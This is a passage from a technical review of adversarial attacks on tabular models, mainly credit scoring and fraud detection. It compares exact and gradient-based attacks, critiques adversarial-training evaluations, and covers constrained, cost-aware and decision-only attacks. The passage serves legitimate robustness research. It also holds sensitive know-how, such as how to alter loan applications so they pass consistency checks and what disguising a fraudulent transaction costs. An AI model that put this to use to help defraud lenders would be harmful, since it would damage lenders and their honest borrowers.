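| B | v at least −0.06 and u at least 0.04 | +1 |
| B | Otherwise | −1 |

The applicant starts with a total of −3. Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, turn this kind of problem into a mixed-integer program in which each question has a variable equal to 1 for yes and 0 for no. Here p₁ stands for "v is below −0.06", p₂ for "v is below −0.03" and p₃ for "u is at least 0.04". Anything below −0.06 is also below −0.03, so p₁ cannot exceed p₂.

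Each row of the table also gets a variable, l₁ to l₅, which is 1 if that row applies. The constraints are

$$\begin{aligned}
& p_1 \le p_2, \qquad l_1 + l_2 = 1, \qquad l_1 = p_2,\\
& l_3 + l_4 + l_5 = 1, \qquad l_3 = p_1, \qquad l_4 \le p_3 \le 1 - l_5,\\
& l_1 - 2l_2 + 2l_3 + l_4 - l_5 \ge 1.
\end{aligned}$$

The first two lines make the answers and outputs consistent, and the last requires approval. The solver then minimises the squared L2 distance,

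$$0.0027\,p_1 + 0.0009\,p_2 + 0.0016\,p_3 .$$

The best solution sets p₂ and p₃ to 1 and p₁ to 0. The applicant raises income by 0.04 and lowers utilisation by just over 0.03, a change of length 0.05. Lowering utilisation alone would take a change of 0.06.

Deciding whether a tree ensemble ever gives a positive score is NP-complete, so some ensembles will be too hard for the solver. Kantchelian and colleagues also offer a faster approximate attack for the L0 norm. It repeatedly makes the single-feature change that raises the score most, until the decision flips. Here it would lower utilisation below −0.06, which changes only one feature but is not the smallest change under L2.

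Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh (2020) developed a fast search for L1, L2 and L∞ distances in *An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles*. The search starts from an adversarial example and considers the combinations of tree outputs that differ from the current one in a single tree. It moves to the combination closest to the original input that still changes the decision, and stops when none is closer than the current one. Starting from the applicant's utilisation-only change, the search switches tree B's output from +2 to +1 and reaches the optimum.

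An attack that moved gradually along the decision boundary would struggle to make the same switch. It would first have to raise income to 0.04 while keeping utilisation at −0.06, which would lengthen the perturbation from 0.06 to 0.072 before it fell to 0.05. An attack that accepts only shorter perturbations would therefore never leave its starting point.

Zhang and colleagues compared their search with Kantchelian and colleagues' exact method on boosted trees. The table shows some of their L∞ results and the average times per input.

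| Data | Distance found ÷ exact minimum | Fast search | Exact method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes records | 1.05 | 0.002 seconds | 0.084 seconds |
| Handwritten digits | 2.07 | 0.237 seconds | 375 seconds |
| Forest cover types | 1.14 | 0.038 seconds | 10 minutes |
| Particle physics (HIGGS) | 1.00 | 0.036 seconds | 52 minutes |

The fast search found perturbations close to the minimum length on all the non-image data, but on digits and clothing images its perturbations were about twice the minimum. They were still much shorter than those from attacks that use only the model's decisions. On digits, two of those attacks produced perturbations about 8 and 14 times the minimum.

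For a small ensemble like the diabetes model, the exact method is fast enough that a tester has little reason to approximate. Zhang and colleagues also cite exact methods that run in polynomial time for simpler tree models, namely single decision trees and boosted trees with only one split each.

Exact distances also show that accurate tree ensembles can be very fragile. Kantchelian and colleagues compared seven types of model that distinguish handwritten 2s from 6s. The boosted trees and the random forest were among the most accurate, but they could be fooled with smaller changes than the other models under every norm.

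Kantchelian and colleagues then trained a boosted model on adversarial examples that changed at most 28 pixels. It was the most robust of their models under L0 but less robust than the original boosted trees under L1, L2 and L∞. The exact solver had not finished on this model after a day, so these comparisons use the best adversarial examples it found within an hour.

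## Do the differences hold on credit-scoring data?

The difference between single-step and iterative gradient attacks almost disappears on loan records, at least when applicants can change only a few fields. Fixed-budget and minimum-norm attacks still behave differently, but which looks more damaging depends on what the lender measures.

Niewzwaag and colleagues used nearly 400,000 loans from the peer-to-peer platform Lending Club. They trained three models to predict whether a borrower would repay: logistic regression, a neural network with three hidden layers, and a transformer (the type of network behind language models) adapted to tables. FGSM, PGD and DeepFool could change four fields: annual income, debt-to-income ratio, revolving credit balance and credit utilisation.

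The L∞ budget was 0.1, a tenth of each field's range after extreme values were removed. The paper does not give the cut-offs, so the budget's exact value in dollars is unknown. If the highest remaining income were $250,000, applicants could overstate their income by about $25,000, a third of the average in the raw data. PGD took 40 steps of 0.01, so it needed 80 queries, compared with two for FGSM.

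The main measure is AUC, the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen payer a better score than a randomly chosen defaulter. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The table shows results for models trained on unaltered data.

| Model | Measure | No attack | FGSM | PGD | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | AUC | 0.904 | 0.862 | 0.862 | 0.870 |
| | Defaulters caught | 75.8% | 65.0% | 65.0% | 56.2% |
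| Neural network | AUC | 0.901 | 0.873 | 0.872 | 0.878 |
| | Defaulters caught | 77.3% | 69.8% | 69.7% | 75.1% |
| Transformer | AUC | 0.905 | 0.868 | 0.868 | 0.856 |
| | Defaulters caught | 75.9% | 65.6% | 65.6% | 50.5% |

### Why one step was enough

FGSM and PGD tie exactly on logistic regression because a single step is optimal for a linear model. FGSM takes that step, and PGD's 40 steps of 0.01 are enough to reach the same corner from any starting point within the budget.

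The attacks also perform almost equally well against the other two models, even though those models are not linear. Averaged over the cross-validation folds, PGD got 1.6 more defaulters past the neural network than FGSM did, out of about 12,300 in each test set, and one fewer past the transformer.

FGSM can be optimal on a nonlinear model. Suppose that, throughout the allowed region, more income always raises the score and more utilisation always lowers it. The best point is then the corner with the highest income and the lowest utilisation, however unevenly the score rises, and the gradient's signs at the original record point there. FGSM fails on the curved loan scorer because extra income stops raising the score partway through the step. Credit models may seldom behave like that over a short distance in four fields, since income and debt each usually move a score in one direction.

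With more fields and larger budgets, the extra steps do matter. In a preliminary test, Niewzwaag and colleagues let the attacks change every feature:

| Budget | AUC under FGSM | AUC under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| 0.05 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| 0.1 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| 0.2 | 0.57 | 0.36 |
| 0.4 | 0.18 | 0.07 |

The attacks perform equally well at the smallest budget, but PGD performs far better at 0.2. We would expect this from the error bound for a single step, which grows with the number of features and with the square of the budget. The restriction to four fields is therefore a large part of why the attacks nearly tied in the main experiment.

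### A smaller fall in AUC can hide more missed defaulters

DeepFool lowers the AUC of logistic regression less than FGSM does, but it causes the model to approve more defaulters. In a test set of about 62,600 loans, the model approved 2,411 extra defaulters under DeepFool and 1,335 under FGSM.

The two measures disagree because the attacks stop at different points. DeepFool leaves a defaulter just over the decision boundary, where the defaulter outranks only the roughly 16% of payers whom the model wrongly flags. FGSM perturbs every defaulter by the full amount. Many of them stay on the refusal side but still overtake some payers, which lowers AUC without changing any decision.

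Of the attacks in the table, DeepFool hurts the transformer most, by both AUC and missed defaulters. Averaged over the folds, however, FGSM lowers the transformer's AUC slightly more, to 0.870 compared with 0.872 for DeepFool. DeepFool still causes more missed defaulters than FGSM after averaging, and this holds for all three models. On average, the transformer caught 60.2% of defaulters under DeepFool and 65.9% under FGSM, while the neural network caught 64.4% and 67.8%.

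AUC can be misleading on its own. The study's fourth attack, salt-and-pepper noise, randomly sets some values to their minimum or maximum without using a gradient. It reduced the AUC of logistic regression to 0.861, slightly below the figure for FGSM, but the model still caught 73.7% of defaulters. The noise did much of its damage by making payers look risky, which would not help a dishonest applicant.

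Niewzwaag and colleagues repeated the study on loans from Prosper, another peer-to-peer lender. The models were much weaker, with AUCs of about 0.70 before any attack. FGSM and PGD again had almost the same effect, lowering the neural network's AUC to 0.588 and 0.587, but DeepFool lowered it further, to 0.545. This is probably because the network wrongly flagged 36% of payers even without an attack, so a defaulter who just crosses the boundary is ranked as safer than all of those payers, more than twice the share on Lending Club. The Prosper test sets held only about 3,900 loans each, and the DeepFool result varied widely between folds.

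### Models that score higher under attack

The study also trained models on a mixture of 80% unaltered and 20% attacked records. The table shows the results for attacked records generated with FGSM.

| Model | AUC, no attack | AUC under FGSM | Defaulters caught, no attack | Defaulters caught under FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.898 | 0.947 | 71.0% | 86.8% |
| Neural network | 0.897 | 0.952 | 68.4% | 84.7% |
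| Transformer | 0.901 | 0.980 | 68.4% | 94.4% |

If a transformer ranks applicants better under attack than without one, robustness alone doesn't explain the improvement, because a robust model would at best rank them equally well in both cases.

The share of payers approved helps to explain the scores. For each model, it stays the same to three decimal places under every gradient attack (88.6% for the transformer). If the attacks had changed payers' records, some decisions about payers would almost certainly have changed. The attacks therefore seem to have altered only defaulters' records, which fits the paper's description of them as pushing defaulters towards the "fully paid" class.

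In that case, an altered record always belongs to a defaulter, which can lead to a form of label leaking. Niewzwaag and colleagues similarly explain that FGSM and PGD shift the mutable fields by a fixed amount, and the trained model learns to recognise the shift. They still describe the result as a large gain in robustness.

The logistic regression row also has a problem, because the share of defaulters caught rises from 71.0% to 86.8% under attack. An attack that follows this model's own gradient towards approval could not cause that rise, since the model is linear and the attack can only raise an applicant's score. Unless the attack code contains an error, the altered records must have come from another model's gradients. Most likely the researchers attacked the model trained on unaltered data, stored the results, and tested every later model on them. This fits their description of evaluating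 each trained model on five test sets.

An exaggerated example shows why that matters. Suppose the original lender uses the straight loan scorer, and every defaulter responds by raising income by 0.1 and lowering utilisation by 0.1. After training on these records, the lender might get a scorer with a weight of −2 on income and 1 on utilisation. The old trick now lowers a defaulter's score by 0.3, so a test that used only that trick would make the new scorer look secure. But an attacker who computes the new gradient would understate income and overstate utilisation, which would raise the score by 0.3.

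The lender can make such a change without losing much accuracy. Logistic regression's AUC on unaltered data fell only from 0.904 to 0.898, probably because most of its predictive power comes from fields the attack cannot alter.

This also weakens the paper's claim that training on DeepFool examples produces "genuine boundary hardening". Logistic regression trained that way identifies 76.5% of defaulters without an attack and 81.3% under FGSM, another rise that an attack computed against the trained model could not produce. To measure robustness, the researchers would have to recompute each attack against each trained model. They should also alter some payers' records, so that alteration no longer reveals which records belong to defaulters.

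The results for models trained on unaltered data do not have this problem, because the attacks lowered the share of defaulters caught, as they should.

### Why DeepFool did not flip every defaulter

DeepFool sets no limit on the size of the perturbation, and on a linear model with two classes its first step should reach the decision boundary. Here it could take up to 100 steps, and it added 2.5% to the perturbation to make sure of crossing. Yet logistic regression still caught about three quarters of the defaulters it had caught before the attack.

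Some of them may have been impossible to attack successfully. Each field has a valid range, so a defaulter whom the model rejects because of a high interest rate or a poor loan grade might still be rejected with the best possible values in all four mutable fields.

DeepFool can also stall when an adversarial example does exist. It calculates how far to move on the assumption that every feature in its gradient is free to change. If some features have reached the end of their range, the step covers only part of the distance. Let q be the share of the gradient's squared length that belongs to features that can still move. On a linear model, the fraction of the original gap that remains after k steps is

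$$(1-q)^k .$$

If an applicant's utilisation is already zero, an attack on the linear loan scorer can only change income. Income accounts for 9/25 of the squared gradient, so each step closes 36% of the remaining gap, and the first moves the score from −0.22 to −0.141. After ten steps about 1% of the gap is left, and stretching the perturbation at the end closes it. If the movable features accounted for only 1% of the squared gradient, 37% of the gap would remain after 100 steps.

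Restricting the attack to mutable fields could have the same effect if the code computed the step length before discarding the other fields. The paper reports setting the other fields' gradients to zero during the backward pass, which should avoid this. The limits on the four mutable fields would still apply.

Reusing stored records could also have contributed, since records on the boundary can fail to fool a slightly different model. This might be why DeepFool's results changed more than FGSM's between the main run and the fold averages. The neural network caught 75.1% of defaulters under DeepFool in the main run and 64.4% on average across the folds, compared with 69.8% and 67.8% under FGSM.

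### TabAttackBench

He et al. compared FGSM, the basic iterative method, PGD, DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack on 11 tabular datasets and four types of model. None of the datasets contains loan applications. The two classed as finance are Adult, which covers census incomes, and house_16H, which covers house prices. The benchmark is still useful here because it uses tables that, like loan data, have mixed and unevenly distributed features, and because it does not reuse attacked records for training.

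The table shows success rates, in percent, for some of the combinations. FGSM and PGD had a budget of 0.3 on features scaled from 0 to 1, and the results for the other two attacks allow perturbations up to a size of 1. The benchmark counts a record as a success even if the model got it wrong before the attack, so the third column gives the error rate without an attack.

| Data | Model | No attack | FGSM | PGD | Carlini-Wagner | DeepFool |
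|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Logistic regression | 16.6 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 20.0 | 83.3 |
| Adult | Neural network | 16.6 | 29.9 | 29.1 | 24.1 | 41.4 |
| house_16H | Logistic regression | 29.7 | 99.5 | 99.0 | 73.7 | 99.9 |
| house_16H | Neural network | 14.2 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 100.0 |
| Higgs (particle physics) | Neural network | 27.7 | 87.0 | 98.6 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| jm1 (software defects) | Logistic regression | 19.3 | 95.7 | 95.0 | 19.3 | 34.4 |
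| phoneme (speech sounds) | Logistic regression | 29.1 | 66.1 | 54.5 | 29.1 | 99.9 |

Eight of the datasets contain only numerical features, which gives 32 combinations of dataset and model. FGSM and PGD came within one percentage point of each other on 17 of them. PGD led by more than one point on nine, and FGSM did on six. Ties like the one on Lending Club are therefore common on tabular data, but a tester cannot assume one. On Higgs, for example, FGSM failed on many records that PGD changed successfully.

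PGD should never do worse than FGSM on a linear model, but its success rate on the phoneme dataset was almost 12 points lower. This happened because PGD took ten steps of a tenth of the budget, too few to reach the best corner of the allowed region from most random starting points. The basic iterative method took the same number of steps but started from the original record, and its success rate on logistic regression equalled FGSM's for all 11 datasets.

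The basic iterative method had trouble of its own on one of the transformers. As the budget grew, its success rate on a dataset of particle measurements fell from 100% to about 40%. He and colleagues traced the fall to overshooting. They cut the step size setting from 0.2 to 0.05 and doubled the number of steps to 20, and the fall disappeared. (The benchmark's list of settings gives a different original step size, a tenth of the budget.)

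The Lending Club results don't show whether adversarial examples exist for the records on which DeepFool fails. On jm1, DeepFool succeeded on only 34.4% of records, including the 19.3% that the model already misclassified. FGSM succeeded on 95.7%, so adversarial examples existed for most of the records on which DeepFool failed. The jm1 model was linear, which shows that a minimum-norm attack with no fixed budget can miss examples that a single step finds even when the decision boundary is flat. Many jm1 features may be close to the bottom of their range, which would stall DeepFool in the way described above.

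### How close the tabular attacks stay

When DeepFool succeeds, its adversarial examples are very close to the original records. On the house_16H neural network, where all four attacks almost always succeeded, the average L2 distance from the original record was 1.01 for FGSM, 0.90 for PGD, 0.14 for Carlini-Wagner and 0.07 for DeepFool.

He and colleagues also measured how many altered records would stand out as outliers. They used the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how much each feature normally varies and which features vary together. On the same network, all the FGSM and PGD records were outliers, compared with 37% for Carlini-Wagner and 42% for DeepFool. A lender that screens applications for unusual combinations of values would therefore be more likely to catch the fixed-budget attacks than the other two.

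Much of this difference comes from the budget. The benchmark used 0.3 throughout because success rates most commonly stopped rising at that point, but on Higgs they stopped rising at 0.07. At a budget of 0.07, the fixed-budget attacks' average L2 distances on Higgs were between 0.19 and 0.25, compared with about 1.3 for FGSM at a budget of 0.3. The distances for DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner were smaller still, at 0.01 to 0.07.

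He et al. conclude that the Carlini-Wagner attack makes subtle changes but often fails. Some of its average distances are tiny because it failed. On jm1 and phoneme, it changed none of the logistic regression model's decisions, so its success rate equalled the model's error rate without an attack, and its average distance was zero.

On a linear model, the distance DeepFool finds is within 2% of the true minimum, so when both minimum-norm attacks succeed, we can use it to estimate how far Carlini-Wagner overshoots. On Higgs with logistic regression, both attacks succeeded on every record, and the average distance was 0.0585 for Carlini-Wagner and 0.0144 for DeepFool, a ratio of about 4. On red-wine data, the ratio was about 1.3. Carlini-Wagner came much closer to the minimum on the small image classifiers for which an exact solver could check it.

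The likely cause is that the attack ran for so few optimiser steps. The journal version of the benchmark reports ten rounds of search for the constant c but not the number of steps in each round. In their earlier preprint, He and colleagues report ten steps per round, with a learning rate of 0.1. This makes 100 steps per record, compared with 200,000 in Carlini and Wagner's own tests.

Ten steps are especially few for an attack that uses the tanh substitution. With Adam, the usual optimiser for this attack, each step changes the substituted variable by roughly the learning rate, so ten steps change it by about 1. A feature that starts at 0.5 can then reach 0.88, but one that starts at 0.001 reaches only about 0.007. Features such as account balances, where a few very large values stretch the range and leave most records near zero, would barely move. For features in the middle of the range,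 a single step can be larger than the distance to the boundary, which would explain the overshoot on Higgs.

The benchmark therefore does not show how Carlini-Wagner would do on tables with its usual number of steps.

### What an attack does to estimated losses

Lenders use a model's predicted probabilities as well as its decisions, for example to set interest rates and reserves. In *Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning*, Baviskar (2025) measured how FGSM and PGD affect these uses, testing a neural network with two hidden layers on a credit default dataset. The budget was 0.05 on standardised features, a twentieth of a standard deviation, and PGD took ten steps of 0.01.

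| Measure | No attack | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.735 | 0.658 | 0.658 |
| Accuracy | 81.3% | 75.6% | 74.3% |
| Calibration error | 0.045 | 0.065 | 0.081 |
| Expected loss | 15,071 | 15,833 | 15,841 |
| Loss exceeded 5% of the time | 37,376 | 37,912 | 38,141 |
| Average loss in the worst 5% of cases | 53,814 | 54,029 | 54,192 |

The amounts are in notional units of money. Both attacks raised expected loss by about 5%, and PGD's extra steps added almost nothing to this increase or to the fall in AUC.

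The two attacks differ more clearly in their effect on calibration. A model is well calibrated if, among loans to which it gives a 20% chance of default, about 20% do default. Calibration error, the average gap between predicted and actual default rates, rose by 0.020 under FGSM and by 0.035 under PGD. AUC depends only on the order in which the model ranks applicants, so an attack can distort the probabilities without changing AUC. A lender that uses its model's probabilities to price loans therefore has a reason to test with PGD even if FGSM produces the same AUC.

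Baviskar calculates expected loss by multiplying each loan's probability of default by the amount at risk and the share the lender would lose, then adding up the results. An attack does not change who repays, so the rise in expected loss must come from the model's predictions. It is a change in the lender's estimate and does not measure money lost to dishonest applicants.

The attacks were also untargeted, so they made payers look riskier as well as making defaulters look safer. Suppose a lender has 100 loans of 1,000 each and would lose the whole amount on any default. The model gives 80 payers a 10% chance of default and 20 defaulters a 40% chance, so expected loss is 16,000. An untargeted attack might move these probabilities to 13% and 33%, which raises expected loss to 17,000. If only the defaulters altered their data, expected loss would fall to 14,600, although the same 20 people would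 still default. Applicants who commit fraud to get a loan would therefore tend to make the portfolio look safer than it is.

Baviskar also trained a version of the network on PGD examples. Its AUC was 0.743 without an attack and 0.666 under PGD. Both figures were about 0.008 higher than the original network's, so the attack lowered AUC by about as much as before. Calibration error under attack improved much more, falling from 0.081 to about 0.03.

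These results come from one author and one network design. The paper's confidence intervals for AUC with and without PGD do not overlap, but they come from resampling and do not measure how much the results would vary if the network were retrained.

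## What changes when the altered record must obey financial rules?

A change can be small by any norm and still produce an impossible loan application. Suppose an applicant asks for $10,000 over 36 months at 1% interest a month. The record also lists the monthly instalment, which follows from the other three fields. With L for the amount, R for the monthly rate and T for the number of months, the instalment is

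$$I = \frac{L\,R\,(1+R)^T}{(1+R)^T-1},$$

or $332.14. An attack might raise the amount by 5% and lower the instalment by 5%. But a loan of $10,500 needs an instalment of $348.75, and the altered record lists $315.54. A simple check would catch it.

*A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space* (Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues, 2021) lists rules of this kind for Lending Club loans: 94 limits on the values of single fields, 19 fields that applicants cannot change, and 10 relations between fields, seven of them non-linear. An attack restricted to fields that applicants can change, as in the Lending Club study, must still satisfy the relations. If an applicant overstates income, for example, the debt-to-income ratio must fall to match.

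Whole numbers and categories also cause problems. A gradient step can produce a loan term of 37.8 months, which no lender offers. Models often store a category such as home ownership as a row of zeros with a single 1, and a small step can turn this into 95% renter and 5% owner. Switching fully from renting to owning changes two of the numbers by 1, which gives an L2 length of 1.41. An L2 budget of 0.5 would therefore rule out a renter falsely claiming to own a home, but still allow an impossible instalment.

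### Why repairing the record can undo the attack

Suppose the lender scores this loan as

$$z = -0.03 + 2a - 3i,$$

where a and i are the fractional changes in the amount and the instalment. The applicant starts with a score of −0.03, so the lender refuses. With a budget of 0.05, FGSM raises the amount and lowers the instalment, and the score rises to 0.22. Recalculating the instalment from the new amount makes the record valid but lowers the score to −0.08, which is worse than at the start. The attack had gained from a contradiction between two fields, and the repair removed the contradiction.

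A valid adversarial example exists. With the rate and term fixed, i always equals a, so the score is −0.03 − a. Asking for $9,500 raises it to 0.02, and the lender approves. The gradient points towards a larger loan because it measures the effect of each field with the others held constant, but under the rule a larger loan lowers the score.

Simonetto and colleagues saw the same failure when they attacked a neural network on 4,000 Lending Club loans. The table shows the percentage of loans for which each attack found a record that obeyed the rules within the budget, a record that fooled the model, and a record that did both.

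| Attack | Obeys the rules | Fools the model | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.00 | 22.20 | 0.00 |
| PGD, then repair by a solver | 2.43 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| C-PGD | 61.68 | 22.03 | 9.85 |
| MOEVA | 100.00 | 99.90 | 97.48 |

The solver looked for a valid record close to PGD's output. It usually found none within the budget, and the few it found no longer fooled the model. The last two attacks, which the paper introduced, account for the rules during the search.

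### CAPGD, MOEVA and their combination

C-PGD turns each rule into a penalty that is zero when the record obeys the rule and grows with the size of the violation. For an equation, the penalty is the difference between the two sides, so the impossible instalment above has a penalty of 33.21. For an upper limit, it is the amount by which the record exceeds the limit. If the record only has to obey one of two rules, the penalty is the smaller of their two penalties. The attack then follows the gradient of the loss minus the total penalty.

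*Constrained Adaptive Attack* found that C-PGD had no effect on five other networks trained on the loan data, and replaced it with CAPGD, which uses momentum and shrinking steps from APGD. CAPGD runs once from the original record and once from a random point, and after nearly every step it recalculates any field that a formula determines.

This repeated repair made a difference only on the loan data. Without it, the robust accuracy of one loan model, TabNet, was 30.4% instead of 6.3%. But repair does not correct the gradient. In the instalment example, the score's gradient would still point towards a larger loan after every repair.

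MOEVA avoids gradients altogether. It is an evolutionary search, which breeds new records from earlier ones and keeps the best:

1. Fill the population with copies of the original record, which already obeys the rules.
2. Create 100 new records by combining pairs of existing ones and randomly changing some mutable fields.
3. Measure each record's probability of rejection, its distance from the original and its total penalty.
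4. Keep 200 records, preferring those that no other record matches or beats on all three measures.
5. Repeat for 100 generations.

This takes about 10,000 forward passes per loan. CAPGD's ten steps from two starting points take about 40 forward and backward passes.

The Constrained Adaptive Attack (CAA) runs CAPGD first and uses MOEVA only on the records where CAPGD failed. The table shows results for Lending Club loans that ended in default, with an L2 budget of 0.5. Success rates are percentages of the loans the model had correctly flagged, calculated from the paper's robust accuracies. An altered record that broke a rule counted as a failure.

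| Model | CAPGD success | MOEVA success | CAA success | CAPGD seconds | MOEVA seconds | CAA seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 61.0 | 84.6 | 88.6 | 5 | 124 | 83 |
| RLN | 99.7 | 98.8 | 100.0 | 1 | 50 | 10 |
| VIME | 96.1 | 64.0 | 96.4 | 1 | 49 | 13 |
| STG | 16.4 | 16.6 | 19.3 | 3 | 60 | 57 |
| TabNet | 90.7 | 98.8 | 99.4 | 4 | 68 | 23 |

CAPGD was 17 to 50 times faster than MOEVA, but neither attack was consistently stronger. On VIME, CAPGD succeeded on about 90% of the flagged loans that MOEVA missed. On TabTransformer, MOEVA alone succeeded on more than a quarter of the flagged loans. Across the paper's four datasets, only CAPGD succeeded on 477 records, and only MOEVA succeeded on 953.

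On botnet traffic, where 360 rules relate the fields to one another, the gradient attack CAPGD did not fool any of the five models on any record. MOEVA fooled TabNet on every record, so a tester who ran only CAPGD would have wrongly concluded that TabNet was robust.

STG withstood most of the attacks on loans, possibly because it learns to ignore many fields and so gives an attacker fewer to exploit. But some of its apparent robustness may come from the attack's limits. STG's robust accuracy under CAA fell from 53.6% to 38.5% when the budget rose from 0.5 to 1, then rose to 48.9% at a budget of 5. A larger budget cannot remove adversarial examples, so CAA must have missed many at 5, probably because the same number of trials had to cover a much larger region.

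### Weighting fields by how closely someone checks them

Even a valid record may look suspicious to a loan officer. Ballet, Renard and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data*, argued that an expert checks some fields more closely than others, so an attacker should put larger changes in the neglected ones. Their attack, LowProFool, gives each field a weight v and minimises

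$$L(x+\delta,\,t) + \lambda\,\|v\odot\delta\|_2 ,$$

where t is the decision the attacker wants, λ sets the importance of staying unnoticed, and ⊙ multiplies each change by its field's weight. This is the weighted sum used in the L-BFGS attack with a different measure of size.

Suppose the lender checks income twice as closely as utilisation, so the weights are 2 and 1. On the straight loan scorer, the shortest L2 change is (0.026, −0.035), with a length of 0.044 and a weighted length of 0.063. The shortest weighted change is (0.009, −0.048). Its L2 length is greater, at 0.049, but its weighted length is 0.051 because it alters income much less.

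Ballet and colleagues found the same trade-off on four credit datasets. LowProFool's changes were on average 1.7 times as long as DeepFool's by the ordinary L2 norm, but smaller by the weighted norm on every dataset. LowProFool fooled the models on almost 95% of records in three datasets and 86% in the fourth. DeepFool succeeded on about 100%, and FGSM on between 0% and 59%.

The weights came from each field's correlation with the outcome, which is only a guess at what an expert would check. A lender may verify income against payslips but accept the stated purpose of a loan without question, regardless of how strongly either field correlates with the outcome. *Investigating Imperceptibility of Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (2024) measured several other signs of tampering and ranked LowProFool behind both DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack. Among other things, LowProFool tended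 to make large changes to fields that normally vary little.

LowProFool also drops unordered categories, treats whole numbers as continuous and ignores relations between fields. When *Constrained Adaptive Attack* required altered records to be valid, LowProFool succeeded on only three records across all four datasets, despite running for 20,000 iterations. CAPGD succeeded on the same three and on more than 6,500 others.

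### Counting changed fields

*CaFA* measures the attacker's effort by the largest change to any ordered field, as a fraction of that field's range, and by the number of fields changed. It limits the largest change to one thirtieth of the range and then reduces the number of fields changed.

CaFA learns its rules from data, so no expert has to write them. Each rule lists conditions that cannot all hold at once. In bank-marketing records, for example, a client whom the bank has never contacted cannot have a known result from an earlier campaign.

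The attack uses TabPGD, a version of PGD that scales each step to the field's range, rounds values in whole-number fields, and changes a category only to another complete category. Like the Carlini-Wagner L0 attack, CaFA then repeatedly freezes the least useful field and reruns the attack until it stops improving. Finally, a solver corrects any rule violations while changing as few fields as possible.

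The table shows results for a neural network that predicts whether a bank's clients will buy a product. The figures are percentages of test records.

| Attack | Fools the model | Obeys the rules | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 100.0 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| PGD, then repair | 30.9 | 48.5 | 14.1 |
| CaFA before repair | 78.1 | 16.2 | 16.0 |
| CaFA | 44.7 | 66.4 | 27.3 |
| MOEVA | 26.7 | 47.5 | 8.8 |

Repair undid most of PGD's successes but fewer than half of CaFA's, probably because CaFA's records needed less correction. Freezing fields barely affected the final success rate (28.4% without freezing) but reduced the average number of changed fields from 6.7 to 4.1 out of 11.

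MOEVA did far worse here than on Lending Club loans, so its ranking depends on the data and on how the tester obtained the rules. About 12% of genuine test records broke at least one of the learned rules, and the rules caught only 75% of the records that the researchers had deliberately made inconsistent. Some attacks counted as failures might therefore have worked in practice, and some counted as successes might not have.

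### Pricing the attack in money

*Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* (Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso, 2022) measures changes to a record by their financial cost to the attacker instead of by distance. For card fraud, it assumes that disguising the type of device costs $0.10, a new email address costs $0.20, and a different type of payment card costs $20 on an illegal market. The attacker's profit is the value of the transaction minus the sum of these costs for the changes made. A fraudster who bought a new card would lose $5 on a $15 purchase but make $180 on a $200 purchase.

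The search is greedy. At each step it tries every available change to a single field and picks the one that raises the model's score most per dollar, (new score − old score)/price. It stops when the decision changes or the money runs out.

Averaged over three fraud models, this search succeeded on 45% of transactions with a budget of $10 and on 57% with $30. A new card costs more than $10, so most of the successes needed only a different device or email address. Against TabNet, the search succeeded more often than a version of PGD adapted to prices, and its adversarial examples were cheaper. They cost on average 3% more than the true minimum, which the researchers found with an exhaustive search. Across all three models the average was 80% more, because a few examples cost more than 100 times the minimum.

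The average profit per successful fraud was between about $10 and $125, depending on the model. On home loans it was between $400,000 and $600,000, but this counts the whole loan as profit, as if the applicant never repaid any of it.

Prices also matter for defence. In tests on home loans, training against attackers with a fixed budget gave little protection from attackers who spend more on larger loans, and sometimes raised those attackers' profit. Training that accounted for the size of each loan helped against both kinds of attacker. However, the prices are rough estimates. Kireev and colleagues also chose fields they could treat as independent, so their search does not handle linked fields such as the instalment.

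*Constrained Adaptive Attack* tested a related graph search, BF*, on Lending Club loans with all the rules in force. BF* succeeded on 12% to 43% of the flagged loans and took 147 to 754 seconds. It beat CAA only on STG, by less than one percentage point.

### Attacking without gradients

An outsider usually can't access the model's gradients, so they can't use FGSM, PGD, CAPGD, DeepFool or the Carlini-Wagner attack without first building a substitute model. They can still use MOEVA if the model returns a probability. MOEVA can also attack tree ensembles without access to the trees, which exact attacks need. Simonetto and colleagues' version produced valid records that fooled a random forest for 41.5% of loans, less than half its success rate on the neural network.

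Kazoom, Ratzabi and colleagues (2025), in *Boundary on the Table*, describe an attack that needs only the model's final decision. It uses a method called SHAP to rank the fields by their influence on the model, then makes larger and larger random changes until the decision flips. A binary search between the last failure and the first success locates the decision boundary. The attack then moves fields back towards their original values one at a time, keeping each move only if the decision stays flipped.

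On credit-card approval data, the attack succeeded on more than 95% of records for every model tested.

| Model | Accuracy without attack | Attack success | Average iterations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 74.8% | 97.4% | 10 |
| Random forest | 80.9% | 95.9% | 10 |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 80.3% | 95.8% | 10 |
| CatBoost (boosted trees) | 82.1% | 96.1% | 10 |
| TabPFN (transformer) | 78.4% | 96.8% | 10 |

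Kazoom and colleagues call the attack query-efficient, but they report iterations, capped at ten, and one iteration can take many queries. Narrowing the gap in the binary search to a thousandth of its original width takes ten queries. Moving the fields back takes up to one query per field per round, so 15 fields and ten rounds could add 150. Ranking the fields takes additional queries, so the total is probably in the hundreds.

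The success rates are also hard to compare with those of other attacks, because the results don't include the size of the changes, and any attack can succeed if the changes are large enough.

### Tabular foundation models

In *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025) tested TabPFNv2 and TabICL, two transformers pretrained on large numbers of artificial tables. A lender supplies up to 10,000 past loans with their outcomes, and the model uses them to classify new applications without further training.

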